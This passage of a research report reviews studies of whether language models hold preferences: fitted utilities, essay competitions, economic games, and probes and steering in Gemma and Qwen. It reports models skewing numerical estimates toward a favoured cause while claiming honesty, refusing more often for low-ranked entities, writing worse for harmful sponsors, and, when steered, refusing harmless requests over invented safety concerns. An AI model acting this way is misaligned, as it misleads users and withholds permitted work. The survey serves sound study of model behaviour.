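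This function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), and the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

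The exchange rate between lives is less direct evidence than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a is small, so even a slight preference for one country's name can produce a very large exchange rate.

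Besides A-or-B choices, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking doesn't depend entirely on the answer format. But the model is still only answering a question about its preferences, without doing anything to save the painting.

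Other researchers have questioned how stable such rankings are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the persona or the way the question was asked. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested models on trade-offs specific to AIs and found that most had no unified preference structure. The forced choice also hides indifference, since a model with no preference must still pick an option.

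### Advice, refusals and reading questions

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences were quite stable, then tested whether those preferences predicted other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to, and also rank 36 of them in a single list. For every model, the ranking from the comparisons and the ranking in the list had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

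To check that the models could handle ranking tasks, Slama and colleagues had them put the same entities in alphabetical order, again both in pairs and as a list. This time the correlation was at least 0.999. The result is also another example of consistent answers that don't reflect a want, since presumably no model wants one entity to come before another in the alphabet.

The preference question was which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". The answer is a judgment, and people's judgments can differ from what they want. Someone may think that a malaria charity does more good than an opera house and still prefer to support the opera house.

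When a simulated user asked which of two entities to give lottery winnings to, the models' advice closely matched their rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. An honest adviser with no stake in the outcome would also recommend the entity it ranked higher, because the best advice for a donor is to support whatever does the most good. The agreement shows that the rankings predict the models' advice on a practical request, but not that the models want the money to go to the entities they recommend.

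The refusals are more revealing, since nobody had asked the models to treat the entities differently. Slama and colleagues resubmitted each refused question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons depending on the entity's rank. When they refused over entities in the top quarter of their rankings, they almost always called the choice a personal decision. For entities in the bottom quarter, they gave this reason only 51–61% of the time and cited neutrality much more often. However, an entity's reputation could explain both results, since a controversial organization may rank low and also trigger a trained habit of avoiding controversy.

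Slama and colleagues tested whether models work harder for entities they rank highly, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked highly. For one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the lowest-ranked entities to 89.5% for the highest-ranked, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to be less accurate for entities it ranked highly, and the other two showed no clear pattern. On longer tasks involving web research and computer security, the entity made no detectable difference to any model's performance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

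Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the rankings may be associations learned from text that are strong enough to produce a consistent list but too weak to affect a model's work.

### Writing for a cause

Trying harder can do little to improve a model's answer to a reading question, because a model that understands the passage will usually get it right. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for tasks on which models do better when asked to try harder. According to Ackerman's post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, strongly urging models to try harder did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve their persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures,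 and translations from Chinese into English.

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and six from Chinese developers. Each model first ranked outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, with the lives being those of people of a certain religion, people from a certain country or animals of a certain species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a Thurstonian model to most of the answers and used it to predict the rest. Its accuracy averaged 0.944 and was at least 0.889 for every language model in every domain.

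Some of this accuracy comes from choices that a function could predict from the number of lives alone, because the models almost always ranked more lives above fewer when the religion, country or species was the same. But accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, which have no such numbers, so the models had fairly settled rankings.

In the main experiment, each model entered a writing competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. The prompts were otherwise identical. For example, an essay arguing for more bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas or one cockroach. Three other language models then compared the two texts without knowing the stated outcomes and decided by majority vote.

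Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to compare other pairs of prompts:

| Difference between the two prompts | Side counted | Share of decided pairs won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to effort or no appeal | Appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
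| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie, and the percentages exclude these. With ties included, the preferred side won about 24 of every 100 pairs and the dispreferred side about 22. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but even at its upper end, the advantage would be only about an eighth of the advantage from the appeal to effort.

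The texts changed just as little. The appeal to effort lengthened the reports on technical failures by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two. Grant abstracts are a possible exception. The preferred side's abstracts won 53.8% of their pairs and were about five words longer, but the first result could easily be chance, and the second was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

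Larger differences in utility did not reliably help the preferred side either. It won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the widest gap, but Ackerman attributes this to the policy domain, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. For policies they ranked high, they wrote no better than when no outcome was mentioned. This fits the harmful-outcome result, in which the offers included funding for bioweapons that target ethnic groups. A sufficiently bad outcome may therefore affect a model's work even if a good one does not.

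### Why the preferred outcomes might have had no effect

The appeal to effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. This is good evidence against the explanation that the models couldn't try harder for the pandas because they were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman also compared texts written for preferred outcomes with texts from the plain prompt, which the appeal had beaten. The texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the decided pairs, so the preferred outcomes had not already pushed the models to full effort.

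The same defence doesn't work for every task. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. Asking for more effort hadn't raised scores on that test either, so the similar results are uninformative. To rule out a ceiling effect, an experimenter should count only the combinations of model and task in which asking for more effort improves the result. In the main experiment, this would remove three combinations, all of them translation tasks.

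The models may also not have believed that a sponsor would pay. When a reader raised this possibility, Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change the writing. He added that when models reasoned in writing, they treated the offer as real much more often than they expressed suspicion. The first reply is less convincing because a model trained not to assist with bioweapons might write badly for such a sponsor even if it thought the sponsor was fictional.

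A better test of belief would let the model check the offer. The experimenter could run real competitions with real donations, let the model look up records of earlier payments, and ask it in a separate conversation how likely the next payment is. If preferred outcomes made no difference even when the model considered payment almost certain, disbelief could not explain the result.

The third possibility is that the models never treated the quality of the essay as a means to the outcome. The prompt asks for a compelling essay regardless of what the sponsor will fund, and ends with "Focus solely on the essay topic". A cooperative model might take this as a reason to ignore the pandas. The appeal to effort doesn't rule this out, because it asks for better writing directly, and a model can comply without reasoning about consequences.

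An experimenter could check whether the task can detect a desire by giving the model one. A system prompt could say that the model cares about giant pandas more than anything else, and the competition could offer to save either pandas or some other animal. If the model wrote better essays for pandas, it would have shown that it can write well to achieve a goal. The fact that its own ranking had no effect would then be strong evidence that the ranking does not motivate it. If the essays for pandas were no better, the task would be unable to detect a desire even in a model instructed to have one.

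Models do respond to outcomes in some tasks where their answer directly determines the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its estimate several times, insisting that it was being honest, until it reached 36 million and the good cause won.

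This makes it less likely that models disregard hypothetical donations, and more likely that the essay competition was too indirect. In the giraffe bet, a model can influence the donation just by naming a number, whereas in the competition it would have to work out that better prose improves the chance of winning. But the bet compares a good cause with a bad one, so it is more like Zhou and Ackerman's harmful outcomes than their choice between pandas and a cockroach. Betley and colleagues also inferred the models' moral values partly from the estimates they were trying to explain.

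Another of their experiments avoids that circularity. They asked models how much they liked human leisure activities. In a separate conversation, they had the models pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they could have used a clock to choose randomly. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If larger experiments confirm this result, it would be the effect on effort that Zhou and Ackerman looked for and did not find.

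Ackerman argues that researchers should assume by default that these models have no desires. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a ranking fitted to pairwise answers does not generally act as an incentive to write well. This is still a serious problem for reading such a ranking as a list of goals the model will pursue.

### From allocation questions to games

Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Muse Glimmer, on tasks closer to the dictator game. The models answered 15 sets of one-off questions about dividing money and paying for environmental benefits. Economists and psychologists had developed most of these sets for people. The models also played three games of up to five rounds each, with a partner whose strategy was described in the prompt.

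Abels and colleagues described both sets of choices with the same utility function. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

U = m[(1 − s)X + sY] − e|X − Y| + gE

where X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, e and g measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and s is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. They also estimated how often a model chose carelessly, repeated itself or ignored later rounds, so that poor planning would not look like selfishness.

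When the models had no instructions about what to value, the questions and the games gave very different estimates. In the questions, s was about one half for all three models, so they gave the partner's money as much weight as their own. In every game, s was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games.

The public goods game illustrates the difference. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.5 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.5 tokens on balance. If s is 0.5 and only money matters, each token contributed changes the player's utility by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15, so the player should contribute everything. If s is zero, each token contributed lowers the player's utility by 0.5, so the player should contribute nothing.

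Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the allocation questions to predict choices in the final round of each game, when players have no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves in all three games than the estimates predicted. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept much more and left their partners with much less than predicted.

Estimates from one game were better at predicting choices in another. In most cases, they correctly predicted the model's next move at least as often as a forecast that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly. But Abels and colleagues tested this on models with personas, whose prompts described in words how much to care about money, equality and the environment. The same persona appeared in both games, so some of the predictive success came from the instructions. The models without personas were consistently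 selfish across the games, but their concern for the environment varied between games. Each game also had only one wording, so we don't know whether the models would still be selfish if the games were described differently.

These results suggest that a dictator game is a poor way to predict how a model will negotiate or share a resource. They don't show that the models answered the questions falsely and revealed their real preferences in the games. A model may answer a question about dividing money as a decent person would, but treat a game with rounds and payoffs as something to win.

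### Generosity inside and outside the laboratory

Economists have had a similar dispute about people. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List argued that laboratory games can exaggerate how generous people are in ordinary life, because participants know that a researcher is watching, the stakes are usually small, and the setting is unfamiliar. List had earlier found that, in a laboratory-style experiment, sports-card dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a real market, where buyers couldn't easily check the quality, dealers who were unlikely to see the customer again mostly didn't give better cards for higher offers.

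Some of the human evidence is encouraging. Abels and colleagues note that economists and psychologists trust their standard questions because people's scores are reliable and predict choices with real money at stake. No one has established that the same is true of language models, although researchers often give them the same questions.

A failed prediction also means something different for people than for models. When experiments failed to predict how List's dealers behaved at the market, that behaviour still suggested that they wanted profit and a good reputation. Those wants also helped to explain why the dealers were generous when a researcher was watching. When a model's ranking fails to predict how it behaves on tasks, researchers seldom have another want to propose, and assuming that the model does what the prompt asks often predicts its behaviour as well as a want would.

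The essay competition also lacks a human comparison. A reader of Ackerman's post asked whether people had done the same task, and Ackerman replied that this was beyond the project's scope and budget. People might well write equally good essays about bike lanes whether they were competing for 60 pandas or one cockroach, especially if they enjoyed writing or wanted to win. If they did, the competition would be a poor test of what anyone wants.

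## Looking for the preference inside the model

A model whose ranking doesn't affect how well it writes may have no preferences, or it may have preferences that essay writing doesn't engage. More behavioural evidence may not settle which is true. With an open-weight model, researchers can also look for the preference in the network's internal activity.

### How probes and steering work

As a network reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and in Gemma 3 27B, each list has 5,376 of them. Researchers build a probe for preferences in four steps:

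1. They have the model choose between many pairs of options and fit a utility to each option.
2. They record the activations when the model reads each option.
3. They look for one weight per activation, so that multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results comes as close as possible to the utility.
4. They test the weights on options they had held back.

If a list had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the weights were 0.5 and −1, the score would be 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. The weights also define a direction in which to change the activations. Adding the weights to the activations gives 3.5 and 0, which raises the score to 1.75. Steering means making such a change while the model runs.

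A probe that accurately predicts a model's choices may only be detecting what the options are about. If a model dislikes harmful requests, for example, a probe that detects harm will predict many of its choices. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), probes perfectly separated prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure within a model's first two layers. The researchers therefore also built a predictor that only counted words, to check whether the wording alone was enough to tell the prompts apart.

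To rule out this explanation, researchers can keep the option the same and change how much the model likes it, for instance with a new persona. If the score follows the change, the probe is detecting more than the topic. But the score could still reflect a by-product of the preference that doesn't affect choices. Testing whether a direction affects choices requires an intervention such as steering.

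Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in a small Qwen model that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word. After training, the preferred word scored highest on this direction among the options 36% of the time, up from 21%. That increase could be a sign of preference, but when they raised a word's score in the user's list of options, the model didn't pick it more often. They concluded that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how attractive the word is.

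### A probe for preferred tasks

The most thorough search for a preference so far is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by Oscar Gilg, Pierre Beckmann, Daniel Paleka and Patrick Butlin, whose conditions for desire appear earlier in this report. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete.

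Gilg and colleagues fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the task's text. On tasks the probe had not seen, its scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

For comparison, they trained another probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers describing its content. This probe did worse, especially on new topics. The task's content therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the first probes' success, although another encoder might have captured more of that content.

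Changing the context gave stronger evidence. When the prompt said "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a particular subject. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject usually showed the largest change in score (36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen).

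They also gave Gemma an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply to each, and read the probe at the end of the reply. Gemma's average score for the harmful version was 4.52 lower as the Assistant but 1.15 higher as Kross. The encoder's score was lower for the harmful version under both personas, by 3.23 for the Assistant and 1.01 for Kross, so the reversal probably doesn't come from the text alone.

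This is good evidence that the probe tracks something like "good for the current character" in Gemma, but the reversal appeared only at the end of Gemma's reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both points in Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choices by adding it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. They did this for 150 pairs of tasks, in both orders. With a change equal to 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when they added the direction to that task's activations and about 1% of the time when they subtracted it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

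The result depends on where and how one steers. The effect was strongest at layer 23 and mostly limited to layers 17–26, although the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. An earlier write-up of the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported only a weak effect. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the 99% figure may somewhat overstate the effect.

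Steering had little effect on Qwen's choices. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering by 5% of the activations' average size shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering shifted them by no more than 17 points. Gilg and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen sends each token through only some parts of the network. For now, without a steering method that works, the evidence for Qwen consists of the probe's predictions and how its scores change with context.

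Gemma's choices don't depend on this one direction either, even though changing it can affect them. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed more of them. Gilg and colleagues think that Gemma's choice is probably spread over many directions, although removing one out of thousands may also be too small a change to matter.

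### What the personas share

The evil persona, Kross, allowed a test of whether the probe had learned only the Assistant's tastes. Kross's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that predicted only the Assistant's preferences should have had about the same negative correlation with Kross's utilities. Instead, when Gilg and colleagues applied the Assistant's probe to the activations Gemma produced as Kross, its scores correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243.

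That prediction accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities, but it has the opposite sign from what the Assistant's tastes would predict. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' utilities would predict. Steering with the Assistant's direction moved the other personas' choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

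A chess program can use one formula to evaluate positions for both sides, reversing the sign for black because the sides have opposite goals. Something similar seems to happen in Gemma, where the Assistant and Kross partly share a way of representing what is good but differ on which things are good.

If the same direction favours harmless tasks for one character and harmful ones for another, the preferences do seem to belong to the characters, as the role-play objection holds. But this result weakens the objection's other claim, that a character's choice is only a matter of wording and nothing inside the network evaluates the options. At least in Gemma, playing a character seems to include representing the options as better or worse for that character.

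Gilg and colleagues found nothing that contradicts the simulator argument that the network itself has no stake in the outcome. Each probe's errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. If one agent were playing all the characters, the probes might instead have picked up some of that agent's preferences under every persona. The errors resembled the preferences of the mathematician, the strategist and several other personas about as much as they resembled the Assistant's. Probes of this kind could still miss a common preference that has little to do with choosing tasks.

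The sharing may also be limited to characters that a prompt creates. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe barely predicted the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's probe barely predicted the Assistant's (0.05). In a small Llama model, however, the Assistant's probe did carry over to eleven characters that other researchers had created by training.

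### Whether the direction tracks obedience or description

Kross's prompt tells the model to like harmful tasks, so the direction might track how well a task fits the instructions. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. By adding the direction to the harmless task in a pair, they could make Kross choose it, against his prompt. If the direction represented obedience to the prompt, adding it to either task should have pushed Kross towards the harmful one. Steering also worked nearly as well when they moved the persona to an earlier message. The original probe came from choices made without a persona prompt, and the trained Llama characters didn't have one either.

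Steering Gemma in open conversation made it uncooperative at both extremes, but for opposite reasons. At one extreme, it refused harmless requests because of safety concerns it had invented, and at the other, it turned down work as beneath it. If the direction represented obedience, one of the extremes should have made Gemma more cooperative.

Together, these results make simple obedience unlikely, but Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out every similar explanation. For example, adding the direction to a task's words might mark that task as the one to do without making it seem any better.

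The direction may also represent more than preference. The probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) describes a single direction in another Qwen model that affects judgments of value, sentiment and truth. If Gemma has a similar direction, it might be better described as a general positive judgment than as a desire.

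A harder question is whether the network represents what is good or what its character would consider good. A novelist has to keep track of what a villain would enjoy but doesn't need to want any of it. If someone changed the novelist's mind about what the villain would enjoy, the villain would act differently on the page. Both the probe and the steering results are consistent with a network that represents its character's preferences in this way.

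An experimenter could test this by asking Gemma, as the Assistant, to predict which task Kross would choose. If the direction tracked Kross's tastes just as strongly when the model was only predicting them, it would seem to represent knowledge about a character. If it still tracked the Assistant's tastes, it would be more closely connected to the model's own choices.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, similarly found one direction in a small Qwen model for acting generously and another for expecting generosity from others. Steering with the expectation direction changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering with the acting direction did. So this model at least partly separates what it will do from what others will do, but nobody has shown the same for Gemma's preferences.

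### A parallel test for belief

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 personas from the past, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each persona, they collected false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and false statements that the persona would have rejected. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

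They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they had the model assert a false belief, told it that many experts disagree, and checked whether it stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table compares three kinds of training. Ordinary character training used answers written in the persona's voice. Deeper character training also taught the model the persona's outlook and had it describe itself in character. The third kind used bad medical advice, which made some of the model's other answers malicious too.

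| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable because it covers different statements. Its truth score rises for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

With a prompt or ordinary character training, the model played its part convincingly but hardly changed what it represented as true. After ordinary character training, it defended true statements from the persona's era 65% of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to any challenge. Sturgeon and colleagues quote an exchange in which the model, still speaking as Darwin, took back its claim about the aether and explained that he was "no physicist".

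Deeper training had more effect, so whether a model believes the role it plays depends on how it came to play that role. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. But the model was also more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, and the agreement between these two imperfect measures is better evidence of belief than either alone.

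Comparing these results with Gemma's suggests that a persona prompt can change what a model represents as good more easily than what it represents as true. The two teams used different models and characters, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a model told to be a paid participant might adopt the participant's preference for money without representing the payment as real.

### The same experiment in a dictator game

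Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks, but a model could represent how good a task is without representing how good a division of money is. Researchers have looked for generosity inside models, as Cook and colleagues did with control vectors, but they have usually started by instructing the model to be generous or selfish.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* comes closest to looking for this preference in a dictator game. It used Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 49% of the pot when the prompt called it "generous", 22% when the prompt called it "selfish", and 46% when the prompt used neither word. The researchers broke the model's activations down into simpler components, called features, and picked those that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. When they ran the generous prompt but set one group of these features to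 their values from the selfish prompt, the average gift fell by about 10 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of other features lowered it by less than 1 point.

A steering direction built from the dictator game also affected choices in other games. In a trust game, where a player can invest money with a partner who may return some of it, steering raised the average investment from 16% to 43% of the player's money, and steering the other way lowered it to 3%. A habit confined to the dictator game would not explain these effects.

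But in every reported effect, positive steering increased a number, such as the minimum offer the model would accept as the responder in the ultimatum game. To check whether steering affected numbers in general, the researchers used three trick questions from a reasoning test, and the answers hardly changed. However, those questions have correct answers, which may have kept the model's responses from shifting. A better check would be to ask the model a question with no correct answer, such as how many of 100 marbles to paint red.

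The labels used to train a probe can also be misleading. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* trained probes on a model's own choices, and the probes classified held-out choices correctly 82% of the time. For the ultimatum game, the researchers labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". But a selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so accepting one doesn't show altruism. Since models tend to accept larger offers, such a probe could also do well just by detecting the size of the offer.

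To repeat Gilg and colleagues' experiment with money, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the preference.** Have the model choose between pairs of divisions, such as 5–5 and 9–1, without a persona or an instruction to be fair. Vary the amounts, the story and the order, and fit a utility to each division.
2. **Train the probe.** Test it on new amounts and stories, and compare it with a formula that uses only the size of the gap between the shares. A probe could predict a taste for equality almost perfectly by reading that gap, so a high correlation would mean even less here than it does for tasks.
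3. **Change the context.** Say that the other player already has 8 dollars. A 9–1 split now leaves both players with 9, while a 5–5 split leaves them with 5 and 13. If the probe tracks equal outcomes, its score for 9–1 should rise above its score for 5–5.
4. **Steer.** Raise the uneven division and lower the even one, then do the reverse, with random directions as a control. Use the same direction, without retraining, when the model sets a rent or divides computing time between two users.
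5. **Remove the direction.** See whether the even splits disappear, and whether fair conduct outside the game disappears with them.

Researchers could repeat the third step with a ruthless persona to test whether the preference belongs to the Assistant. They could also use a truth probe to check whether the model represents the statement "the other player will receive the money" as true.

Even if the direction completely controlled the model's choices, it might not be a desire. A direction that made the model write "A" would control every choice between A and B without being a desire for the letter. To find out whether the direction also motivates the model, researchers could return to the essay competition and raise the direction on the words "60 giant pandas" in the sponsor's offer. If the essays about bike lanes got better, and raising the direction on unrelated words had no effect, the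 direction would have some of the effects of a desire.
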